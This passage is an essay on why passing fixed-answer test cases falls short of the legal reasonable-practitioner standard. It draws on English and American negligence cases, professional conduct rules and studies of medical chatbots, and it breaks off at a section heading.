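# Why passing fixed test cases falls short of the reasonable-practitioner standard

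## What standard are professional advisers held to?

The reasonable-practitioner standard legally requires a professional to act as a competent member of the same profession would in the same circumstances. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries apply it when a patient or client sues over bad medical, legal or financial advice. Regulators and professional bodies enforce related duties through written codes. Developers of AI systems that give such advice mostly judge them differently. They collect questions, decide the acceptable answers in advance, run the system and count the matches. How much a high score shows about whether a system meets the legal standard depends on what the standard requires and who decides whether an adviser has met it.

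### Negligence, and rules that need no loss

Most lawsuits over careless professional advice include a claim in negligence. To win that claim, the claimant has to prove four things: the adviser owed her a duty of care, the adviser breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is seldom in dispute between a professional and a client. A doctor takes it on when she begins to treat a patient, a lawyer when he agrees to act. Advice alone can also create it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a person who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care to someone who he knows, or should know, will reasonably rely on it. The claimants in that case, an advertising agency that had trusted a bank's reference about a customer, lost all the same, because the bank had given the reference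 expressly without responsibility. (Whether anyone owes such a duty for the advice of an AI system is a separate matter.)

Someone who owes a duty breaches it when their conduct falls below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), a study of how language models judge legal reasonableness, describes the ordinary level as somewhere between extraordinary and minimal care. A professional must take the care that a reasonable practitioner would take. Taking less is a breach whether or not it hurts anyone.

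A professional can breach the standard of care without being liable for the harm that follows. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), three men came to a casualty department, and the doctor on duty told them, without seeing them, to go home and call their own doctors. One of them died some hours later of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had been negligent in failing to examine him, but there was little or no chance that he would have received the only effective antidote in time. The negligence had therefore not caused his death, and the claim failed. For this reason, the finding on breach in a negligence case is a better guide to the quality of the advice than who won.

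A regulator or professional body can enforce its conduct rules without proof that a breach caused a client any loss. A lawyer who leaves a client's letters unanswered for six months has broken the rules on communication even if she wins the case. Discipline is meant to protect future clients as well as past ones, so a regulator has no reason to wait until someone is harmed.

### The English cases: Bolam, Bolitho, Montgomery

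English law's basic test for professional breach comes from a judge's direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam, a voluntary patient at a mental hospital, agreed to electroconvulsive therapy. The staff did not warn him of the risks, give him a muscle relaxant or restrain him, and he broke his hip sockets during the convulsions. Medical witnesses explained that many doctors opposed relaxant drugs and that holding a patient down could itself cause fractures. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. He added that a doctor may not "obstinately and pig-headedly" persist with an old technique against substantially the whole of informed opinion. The jury found for the hospital.

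*Bolam* allows a range of acceptable practice. Two doctors can treat similar patients in opposite ways, and both may meet the standard if each has responsible colleagues who would do the same. The body of opinion can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about eleven spinal specialists in a field of more than a thousand surgeons.

Critics objected that this let the profession judge its own conduct. The House of Lords partly answered them forty years later in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. The doctor responsible had not come when nurses called her, and the hospital admitted that this was a breach of duty. Her defence was that she would not have intubated the boy (put a tube into his airway) even if she had come, so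 her absence made no difference. The court therefore had to decide whether failing to intubate him would itself have been negligent. Five experts said they would have intubated him and three said they would not. The trial judge said that, as a layman, he would have sided with the five, but he did not think the other three illogical, and he dismissed the claim.

The House of Lords upheld the trial judge's decision and qualified Bolam. A court may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for instance because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected such cases to be rare. The qualification does not let a judge choose between two defensible opinions, so the trial judge's own preference for intubation was irrelevant.

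Both cases leave the profession to judge the quality of a professional's decision, though the court can overrule it. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) removed one large part of an adviser's work from that approach. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have larger babies, and they face a 9 to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck after the head has emerged. Doctors call this shoulder dystocia and treat it as a major emergency. Lasting injury to the baby is much rarer. About 0.2% of shoulder dystocia cases among diabetic mothers damage the nerves of the baby's arm, and in fewer than 0.1% the cord becomes trapped, which can cause cerebral palsy or death.

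Mrs Montgomery's consultant, Dr Dina McLellan, knew of the risk and did not mention it. She thought the danger to the baby was very small, and she believed that any diabetic woman she told would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in mothers' interests. Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but had never asked about specific risks. During the birth, the baby's shoulders stuck and twelve minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. He has cerebral palsy.

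The Scottish courts applied Bolam and its Scottish equivalent. Two experts for the health board supported Dr McLellan's silence, and the trial judge found no breach because he could not call their view irrational. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that identifying a procedure's risks and the possible treatments takes medical skill, but the decision to run those risks is the patient's, who may have reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. If doctors' own habits determined how much to disclose, the law would approve differences in disclosure that reflect only how much respect particular doctors have for their patients.

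A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), where an operation on one eye carried a risk of blindness in the other. The patient was already blind in the eye to be treated and had asked anxiously about the risks, so the warning mattered far more to her than it would have to most people.

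The Supreme Court added that nobody can reduce materiality to a percentage, because it also depends on the nature of the harm, the patient's life, the benefit she hopes for and the alternatives open to her. It described the advisory role as a dialogue, which a doctor does not achieve by bombarding the patient with technical facts or collecting a signature on a consent form. The duty to disclose has exceptions for emergencies, patients who do not want to know, and disclosures that would seriously harm the patient's health, but a doctor may not use the last exception to steer her away from a choice he dislikes.

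The justices listed the objections to their approach: consultations are short, some patients would rather trust their doctor, defensive practice and litigation may increase, and outcomes in court become harder to predict. They conceded the last point but accepted less predictability in order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. They decided causation on Dr McLellan's own evidence that Mrs Montgomery would no doubt have requested a caesarean if told of the risk.

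The *Bolam* test still governs diagnosis and treatment. The Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that it also governs which alternative treatments are reasonable to discuss with the patient. In *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), a High Court judge applied the *Montgomery* approach to investment advice, holding that the practice of advisers does not determine how fully an adviser must explain a risk to a client.

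### The American restatement of reasonable medical care

American law reached a similar standard from a different starting point. For most of the twentieth century, textbooks taught that doctors met the standard of care by doing what doctors customarily did. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) attributes this deference to the beliefs that lay jurors could not sensibly condemn a widely followed medical practice and that doctors could be trusted to put patients ahead of profit. Some courts took this deference far. In 2017, for example, Wisconsin's highest court affirmed a ruling under which customary care did not have to be scientifically tested.

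Custom proved to be an awkward standard. Expert witnesses often don't know what fraction of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did. Patients vary so much that for many of them no prevailing practice exists. Common practice can also be poor. Peters notes that fifteen years after a major study had shown the value of strict glucose control in diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was receiving the recommended number of annual tests. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and another nine had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard, together roughly 40% of the states.

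The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, publishes "restatements" that set out the common law of the US states. Courts don't have to follow them, but many do. In 2024 the institute's members approved its first volume on medical malpractice, part of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Under Section 5, a doctor gives reasonable medical care if other doctors of the same kind would regard her skill, knowledge and care as competent for the situation she faced. A jury may consider customary practice, but may also find that it falls short of reasonable care.

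The main dispute during drafting was how much weight to give custom. Early drafts treated prevailing practice as the presumptive standard, which patients' lawyers strongly opposed. The compromise text describes prevailing practice as usually competent, but the final test is what other professionals regard as competent. Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the result, thinks the change is much less radical than the textbooks suggest, since many courts had already made it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues, 2025), written for doctors in the medical journal JAMA, calls it a shift away from strict reliance on custom. The paper also warns that states may adopt the new standard at different times and to different degrees, and that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

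The standard requires a minimum of competence, not excellence. *Malpractice* (2025), epocrates' digest of the JAMA article for clinicians, points out that a doctor of below-median skill may still meet it. Requiring at least median skill would make little sense, because half of any profession is below its median.

### What the conduct rules require

Doctors in the United Kingdom answer to the General Medical Council, which can restrict or remove their right to practise. In its guidance, the Council tells doctors to listen to patients' concerns and give patients the information they want or need in a way they can understand. Broadly similar guidance was already in force in 1999, but nobody mentioned it to the Scottish courts that first heard Mrs Montgomery's case.

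Each American state adopts its own rules for lawyers, generally modelled on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably calls for, and the official comment treats inquiry into the facts as part of competence. Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence and promptness. Under Rule 1.4 the lawyer must keep the client reasonably informed, respond to reasonable requests for information, and explain the matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, which is close to what the UK Supreme Court expected of Dr McLellan. A lawyer who breaks any of these rules can be reprimanded, suspended or disbarred. A violation does not by itself give the client a claim for compensation, though a court may treat it as evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care.

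Financial regulators are the most explicit about the individual client. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has since 2020 covered brokers who make recommendations to retail customers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put the firm's interest first. The rule contains separate obligations on disclosure, conflicts of interest and internal compliance, and the one that most resembles the reasonable-practitioner standard is its care obligation. The broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what he recommends, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits at least some customers. He then needs a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the best interest of this customer, in light of an investment profile that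 includes age, other investments, tax status, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. A series of trades that are each defensible can still breach the obligation if together they are excessive. (Investment advisers, whom American law regulates separately from brokers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, that is, a duty of loyalty as well as care.)

The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation is suitable, meaning that it fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for loss. A firm must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. If it cannot, it must not make the recommendation. An adviser who recommends a good product without gathering this information has therefore still broken the rules. The Authority can fine the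 firm whether or not the client lost money, but a private client must show a loss to recover damages.

### Rules, standards, and who applies them

These codes use the word "reasonable" throughout, which makes most of their conduct rules what legal theorists call standards rather than rules. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and a radar reading of 50 proves that a driver broke it. A duty to take reasonable care is a standard, and applying it takes judgment about the circumstances. Patel and colleagues use the example of a spill on a grocery store's floor. The law requires the store to act with reasonable care, not to mop up the spill within a fixed time such as three minutes. How quickly the store must act may depend on how busy the aisle is, how slippery the liquid is and how many staff are available.

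The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges a particular act. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they work badly in cases lawmakers did not foresee. Standards can fit such cases, but they leave people less certain what the law requires of them.

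Professionals make their own rules for applying a standard, and Dr McLellan's evidence shows how such a rule can go wrong. It was general practice to offer a caesarean to diabetic mothers when the baby's estimated weight reached 4.5 kilograms. She sensibly lowered the threshold to 4 kilograms for Mrs Montgomery, who was small. She then estimated the weight at 3.9 kilograms and did not offer a caesarean. The estimate had a margin of error of 10% either way, and she had calculated it for a date five days before the planned delivery. She accepted in court that using the right date would have put the estimate above 4 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. The Supreme Court did not base its decision on the threshold. In the justices' view, Mrs Montgomery was entitled to hear about the risk and discuss the alternative, and this did not depend on whether the estimate reached 4 kilograms.

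Language models seem to handle the vocabulary of standards reasonably well. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, to 26 models and compared the replies with those of 500 people. The models broadly tracked the human answers, but their replies varied less, and they occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The questions were short, asked only for a number and called for lay rather than professional judgment, so the study is only loosely relevant to professional advice.

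Courts and tribunals apply the reasonable-practitioner standard after the event. In England a judge sitting alone now decides almost every negligence claim, while in the United States a jury often does. Disciplinary tribunals and regulators' panels apply the conduct rules. All of them must work out what the adviser knew, or should have found out, at the time, and guard against hindsight. Few judges or jurors could say unaided what a competent obstetrician would do, so each side usually calls expert witnesses. In *Montgomery*, the mother and the health board each called two experts on what one doctor should have told one patient, and the final judgment came more than fifteen years after the birth.

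Jury trials of malpractice claims are slow and not very consistent. In the research that Peters reviews, patients won about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers thought they should win, and 10 to 20% of those that the reviewers rated as weak. Juries seem to give doctors the benefit of the doubt. But physician reviewers typically disagree with one another in 25 to 30% of cases, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the difficulty of judging the care and would remain if doctors replaced the jurors.

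### What a fixed test case is

A fixed test case is a test item with inputs and an accepted answer, or scoring criteria, written before the system runs. A test suite is a set of these cases that developers run together to produce a score or a pass. In Kaplow's terms, a fixed test case has the timing of a rule because its author decides beforehand what counts as a good answer. Marking can then be as mechanical as reading a radar gun.

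A medical test case might describe a 58-year-old man who is sweating heavily and has had crushing pain in his chest and left arm for forty minutes. The system must say what he should do, and the accepted answer is to call an ambulance immediately. The system passes if its reply contains that advice and fails if it suggests an antacid or an appointment next week.

In a legal example, a woman slipped on a wet floor in an English shop on 3 March 2023, hurt her back, and knew at once that she was injured and who was to blame. The question is the last day she can start a claim for her injury. The usual limit is three years, not counting the day of the accident, so the accepted answer is 3 March 2026.

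A financial test case could describe a client who has £20,000, needs all of it in six months for a house deposit, and cannot afford to lose any. The options could be a fund of company shares, a ten-year bond or an easy-access savings account with deposit protection. The accepted answer is the savings account. But the question already includes when the client needs the money and how much of it she can afford to lose, which the suitability rules require the adviser to find out.

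## Why is a right answer neither enough for reasonable care nor required by it?

A court that applies the reasonable-practitioner standard looks at how the adviser behaved, while a test scores the answer a system gave. Careful advisers are right more often than careless ones, but in a single case a careful adviser can be wrong and a careless one right. A fixed test case leaves out most of what a court would use to tell the two apart.

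### What a pass is evidence of

To build a fixed test case, the author supplies some facts, asks a question, writes an answer key of one or more accepted answers, and chooses a scorer. The scorer may be a person, a program that compares text, or a language model that scores another system's replies (a model judge).

In the case of the woman who slipped on a wet floor in March 2023, the test author gives the system all the facts it needs. A solicitor would have had to get those facts from her. He would also have asked her age, because the three-year time limit does not start to run for an injured child until she turns eighteen. The test author also supplies the question, whereas a real client is more likely to ask whether she can get any money for her back, and the solicitor has to notice that a deadline is approaching. The answer key contains a single date, which is fair here because a statute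 fixes it. The scorer sees only the system's reply.

A system that added three years to any date in the question would pass. But if a woman who was sixteen when she fell asked in April 2026, it would tell her she was too late, even though she would have until at least March 2027.

A pass therefore shows that the system, given these facts in these words, produced a reply that the scorer matched to the key. Anyone who treats the pass as evidence of competent legal advice also assumes that the system would have obtained the facts from a client, noticed that the deadline mattered, and used a method that works for other clients. They also assume that competent lawyers would accept the key. Some of these assumptions are safe for some tests, but the pass itself is weak evidence for any of them.

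A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the quality it is said to measure. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. The wet-floor case is a good test of whether a system can apply the three-year rule to stated facts, but a poor test of whether it is a competent legal adviser. A developer who reports the score and makes only the narrower claim has done nothing wrong.

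A well-known 2017 paper in *Nature* reported that a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) classified skin cancers as well as experienced dermatologists. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau cite the result in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) as a sign of what is coming, but in a footnote they quote the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who objected that classifiers and dermatologists "perform fundamentally different tasks". A dermatologist has to cope with unpredictable changes in her work, whereas the classifier achieved its low error rate on a fixed set of test data.

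A failed test case can be more informative than a passed one. If a system suggests an antacid to a man with crushing chest pain, no competent doctor would defend the reply, and one such reply is enough to show a serious fault. But a failure shows this only where competent practitioners agree on the answer.

### Two advisers and one fund

Suppose a client has inherited £20,000 and asks where to invest it. Anna, a financial adviser, asks what the client earns and owes, what other savings she has, when she will need the money and how she would feel if she lost a third of it. The client has a steady job, no debts and six months' wages in the bank, and she does not expect to need the money for ten years. Anna recommends a fund of company shares and explains how far it could fall. Five years later the fund has risen by 40%. Anna gave the right answer and took care in reaching it.

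Suppose the same client had gone to Ben, who asks her nothing and recommends the same fund because he recommends it to everyone. She makes the same 40%, so she has no loss to sue for, but Ben has still broken the suitability rules and fallen below the standard of care by not asking her anything.

If someone wrote a test case about this client, the question would include her job, savings, plans and lack of debts, and the answer key would list the share fund. Anna and Ben would both pass, and they would also pass a thousand such cases if none of the clients had debts.

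Ben's next client also has £20,000, but she owes £15,000 on credit cards at 24% a year. He asks her nothing and recommends the fund. Paying off the cards would have saved her £3,600 in interest in the first year, a return no adviser could reasonably expect from a share fund. The fund falls by 30%, and she loses £6,000 on top of the interest. Ben's answer is wrong this time, and she has a strong claim against him. But a court would find the same breach in the case of the client who made money, because Ben took no care with either of them. If a test question had listed her debts, Ben might have given the right answer, because he wouldn't have had to ask about them.

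Anna can also be wrong. Suppose the fund had fallen by 30% in the year after her advice, and the client had unexpectedly lost her job, used up her savings and had to sell. With hindsight, the savings account would have been better. But Anna had asked about the job, nothing suggested it was at risk, and the client had understood that the fund could fall. Anna would still have met the standard, and her client would have no claim.

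Ben's lucky client shows that a right answer is not enough for reasonable care, and Anna's unlucky client shows that reasonable care does not require one. Results are still evidence, because over several hundred clients, Anna's would probably do better than Ben's, some of whom would have debts or need their money next year. But the difference would appear only if the clients came in without mentioning their debts, as real clients do.

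### When competent practitioners disagree

In Anna's unlucky case, the answer was wrong because of what happened later. An adviser's answer can also be marked wrong just because she disagrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), a patient had symptoms that pointed to tuberculosis. Two consultants thought that Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that needed early treatment, was also possible, so they operated to take a biopsy from the patient's chest without waiting for the results of a sputum test. The operation damaged a nerve that controls the left vocal cord, which can happen even when the surgeon operates properly, and the patient turned out to have only tuberculosis. Experts disagreed about whether the consultants should have operated. The trial judge preferred the evidence against them and found negligence, but the higher courts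 reversed him.

Lord Scarman said in the House of Lords that a judge's preference for one respectable body of professional opinion over another does not establish negligence. In matters of professional judgment, he said, there is "seldom any one answer exclusive of all others". The patient also could not win by showing that later events had proved the operation unnecessary, if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision at the time.

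A test author who turned this patient's notes into a test case would have to choose one correct answer. Since the illness proved to be tuberculosis, "wait for the sputum results" might seem the natural choice, and both consultants would then fail. An author who had consulted different experts might choose "take a biopsy now", and a doctor who preferred to wait would fail instead, although a court could find either doctor competent.

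In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the care of a man who had twice come into hospital with chest pains. A cardiologist who saw him did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain at the time and she had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died the day after he left hospital for the second time, and pericarditis was part of the recorded cause. A responsible body of doctors supported her view that the drugs were not a reasonable option for him. The court held that she had not been negligent, even if another responsible body of doctors thought the drugs reasonable. Her decision would fail any test case whose answer key required offering an anti-inflammatory.

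Putting several accepted answers in the key helps when the test author knows the full range of defensible practice, but in England a dozen specialists whom the author has never met can be enough to make a practice defensible. The author could instead write cases only where the profession agrees, such as the man with crushing chest pain. The scores would then be fairer, but the test would leave out the decisions for which people most need a professional's judgment.

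### What the adviser could have known

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is the standard English authority against judging professionals with hindsight. On 13 October 1947, Dr Graham, an anaesthetist at a Chesterfield hospital, gave spinal injections to two men having minor operations. Both were left permanently paralysed from the waist down.

The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules. Needles sometimes picked up germs from the outside of the glass, so Dr Graham and his senior colleague had begun to soak the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see. Dr Graham knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, and he had checked each ampoule for cracks before using it, but he did not know that cracks could be invisible. Hardly any competent anaesthetist in 1947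 would have known this, since the first warning to the profession in Britain came in a 1951 textbook.

The Court of Appeal held that Dr Graham had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Some hospitals had been colouring the phenol with a strong dye, which would have revealed the leak, but Dr Graham had never heard of this precaution, and its use elsewhere was not enough to make him negligent.

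Judged by outcome, the two injections were terrible mistakes, so *Roe* is a clear case of a wrong answer given with care. It also bears on the answer keys for diagnostic test cases, where the accepted answer is often the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, perhaps after an operation or a post-mortem. Such a key is a sensible measure of diagnostic accuracy, but using it to measure reasonable care builds in hindsight, because a doctor who saw the patient on the first day may have had good grounds to suspect something else.

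An answer key also goes out of date. An examiner writing in 1947 might have accepted phenol soaking as good practice. A doctor who refused to use it in 1951, after reading the new textbook, would have failed that examiner's test because the doctor's knowledge was more current.

### If the system is right more often

A critic may fairly object that the argument so far has relied on single cases. Ben was careless and still got one case right, but over a thousand real clients his carelessness would show in his results. Courts examine an adviser's conduct partly because they cannot tell skill from luck in a single result. A developer can run a system on ten thousand cases, where luck largely cancels out. If the system's clients still did better than those of careful human advisers, it would be hard to say what was careless about it. Many patients would choose an inscrutable machine that misses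 one cancer in twenty over a conscientious doctor who misses one in ten, and the critic can ask why a court should call the machine's care inferior.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that American courts eventually won't. They begin with a 1932 case about the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio and so missed a storm warning. Tug owners had no general custom of carrying radios. Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent all the same, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. (Dr Graham escaped liability for not using the dye because he had no reason to suspect the danger, whereas everyone at sea knew about storms.)

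In a 1947 case about a barge, Hand put the reasoning into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose a diagnostic system costs £50 per scan and lowers the chance of missing a cancer from 3% to 2%, and a missed cancer costs the patient £200,000. The expected saving is 1% of £200,000, or £2,000 per scan, so a hospital would find it hard to defend refusing to spend the £50.

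American courts were long reluctant to apply this reasoning to doctors, but that has been changing as they give less weight to medical custom. Froomkin and colleagues expect that once a system misses disease and wrongly finds it significantly less often than doctors do, courts will soon treat failure to use it as malpractice. For a while, a doctor working with the system may do better than either alone. If the system alone later does as well as the two together, they write, it "becomes, or suffices to meet, the standard of care" for that activity.

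They predict this result but do not welcome it. They fear that doctors would lose their skills and that future systems would learn mainly from earlier systems' decisions, making errors hard to detect. They would change the law to require meaningful human participation. Their prediction covers only certain kinds of diagnosis, such as reading scans, and assumes that a doctor still sees the patient.

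Recent results have made the premise much more plausible than it was in 2019. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reports several of them, although she rejects the legal conclusion. Microsoft announced in 2025 that its diagnostic system had reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies on which experienced physicians scored less than a quarter as high. A Max Planck study the same year compared more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic written cases and found that groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined people and models did best, because the two made different mistakes. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a language model beat physicians' scores on several tasks in clinical reasoning. The researchers still called for prospective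 trials, which would follow real patients through their care. (Wolters Kluwer sells a rival clinical product, so it has an interest in playing down benchmark scores.)

These results are impressive even though the cases were artificial, and they suggest that the best systems now diagnose written-up cases better than most doctors. But someone had already examined the patient and recorded what mattered before each case study or vignette reached the system. The critic needs evidence that clients do better when they arrive as they usually do, with vague complaints and undisclosed debts. If a system were superior under those conditions, its record would be strong evidence of care. Superiority on written cases is much weaker evidence, because Ben also does well once somebody has written down the facts.

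### Does Berz's argument apply to a machine's own advice?

Berz, a law lecturer at Oxford, would disagree with the critic even if the system were more accurate in practice. In her view, a doctor is liable in negligence for making an unreasonable choice, not merely a wrong one. A system's accuracy affects the size of a risk, but a court also weighs how serious the harm would be, what precautions would cost and how useful the conduct was. So a doctor does not breach her duty just by declining to defer to a statistically better machine. Berz would expect her to use one only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and she can understand its output well enough to judge it. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), an earlier version of her argument, notes that similar disputes could arise over lawyers'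 litigation software and investment advisers' analysis tools.

In all of these examples, a professional makes the final decision. Berz expressly excludes generative systems, which now answer patients' and clients' questions directly. Each of her reasons has to be checked separately to see whether it applies to them.

Much of her argument depends on what a doctor can know. Doctors usually cannot tell whether the developer's test data resemble their own patients, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. These points do little to excuse a system that advises people directly, because there is no doctor's judgment to compare it with, and for many users the realistic alternative is a long wait or no advice. The company that runs the system can also study its errors far more closely than a doctor could, so it can hardly claim ignorance as a doctor might.

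Her objection to averages carries over better. A system may help patients overall while harming those with rare conditions or those from groups that its training data barely covered. Froomkin and colleagues describe neural networks trained to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. The networks were generally more accurate than models built on known medical rules, but they rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had survived in large numbers because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. A test drawn from the same records would have marked these predictions as correct, and a hospital that acted on them would have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

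A doctor would probably have caught that error. According to *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the governance of medical AI leaves much to the individual provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient. When a system advises someone at home, no provider is present, so Berz's objection is stronger there than in the setting she wrote about. Better statistics could answer part of her objection. If a developer showed that its system did better than doctors in every group large enough to measure, the objection would apply only to patients with unusual combinations of problems.

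Berz also argues that a professional must be able to justify a decision with reasons that others can understand. This applies only partly to machines. Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an AI gives a report and can neither explain it nor change it in response to argument. Current chatbots do both, though the explanation may not describe how the system actually reached its answer. Froomkin and colleagues point out that a doctor's account of her own reasoning may be inaccurate too. A court that accepts a doctor's reasons without verifying that they reflect her actual thinking would need some further ground for demanding more of a machine.

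For a narrow task such as reading a scan, then, the critic has much the stronger argument, provided that the superiority holds in real use and across different kinds of patient. The argument is weaker for advice that depends on what the client wants. A hit rate cannot establish how much risk Anna's client ought to accept with her inheritance, because the answer depends partly on how she feels about losing it. In *Montgomery*, the obstetrician breached her duty by not disclosing the risk of a vaginal birth, whether or not she was right about caesareans. A system with a better record than any obstetrician would have failed Mrs Montgomery in the same way if it had recommended a vaginal birth without mentioning the risk.

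## How do systems that pass tests perform when the facts are missing or unclear?

Most of language models' high scores, like Ben's, come from cases that someone else had already written up. Several research teams have measured how systems perform when the facts have to come from the client. Scores usually fall, sometimes by more than half, and it is not always clear how much of the drop the system caused.

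### The work that a complete case removes

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into a chatbot. A competent nurse who heard the same words on a telephone line would notice that she doesn't know the patient's age, illnesses or medicines, and that food poisoning is only his guess. She would ask about whatever was most likely to change her advice. If he then mentioned a "sugar problem" and an injection he skipped because he wasn't eating, she would weigh that heavily against the harmless explanation, because a diabetic who vomits and misses his insulin may be developing ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill him. She would tell him what she could not rule out by telephone and send him to hospital. Professionals call this last step escalation,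 which for an AI system means passing the case to a human professional instead of deciding it.

Sometimes the only correct response for a lawyer or financial adviser is to decline to advise. British suitability rules require this of financial advisers when information they need about the client is missing.

A fixed test case about this patient might describe a man with insulin-treated diabetes who has vomited since last night, missed a dose, and now has abdominal pain and strange breathing. It would then ask for the most likely diagnosis. The test writer has already noticed the diabetes, asked about the insulin and ruled out the food-poisoning theory. Mentioning the diabetes is also a hint, since test writers seldom give a patient a disease for no reason. If the answer key contains only a diagnosis, a system that asks for a blood test first scores nothing. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs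 by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) warns that question-and-answer benchmarks let missing context go undetected.

In medicine, gathering the facts that a fixed test case supplies may be most of the job. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's own account. That diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases, and examination or laboratory tests changed it in the other 14.

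Clients cannot do this work for the adviser, because they don't know which facts matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then write from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 87% of the details the dispute depended on, and the others included 68% in messages of similar length. The sample is tiny, but most solicitors would expect this result.

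### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of medical chatbots with 1,298 people. Physicians wrote and reviewed ten scenarios, each about a person with symptoms. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to going to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the comparison group used any source they liked.

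The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time and the people using them 44%, according to a reanalysis of the trial by Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. People with a model did no better than people without one on either question.

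Someone with a sudden severe headache mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight. The models answered that kind of question correctly only 56% of the time, even when they had all the facts.

The participants presumably left out symptoms or misread replies, but real patients do both, and the reasonable-practitioner standard expects an adviser to cope with the clients she actually has. The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about that standard. Nobody in it consulted a doctor, so it cannot show how much better a doctor would have done. The participants also were not ill, and someone who actually has a stiff neck can answer questions that no script covers and has a stronger reason to read the whole reply.

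An older comparison had a similar result. Raman and colleagues report that Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) took models that had done well in medical licensing exams, tested them on real hospital patients' records, and saw performance drop by up to 15%. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Where the lost points went

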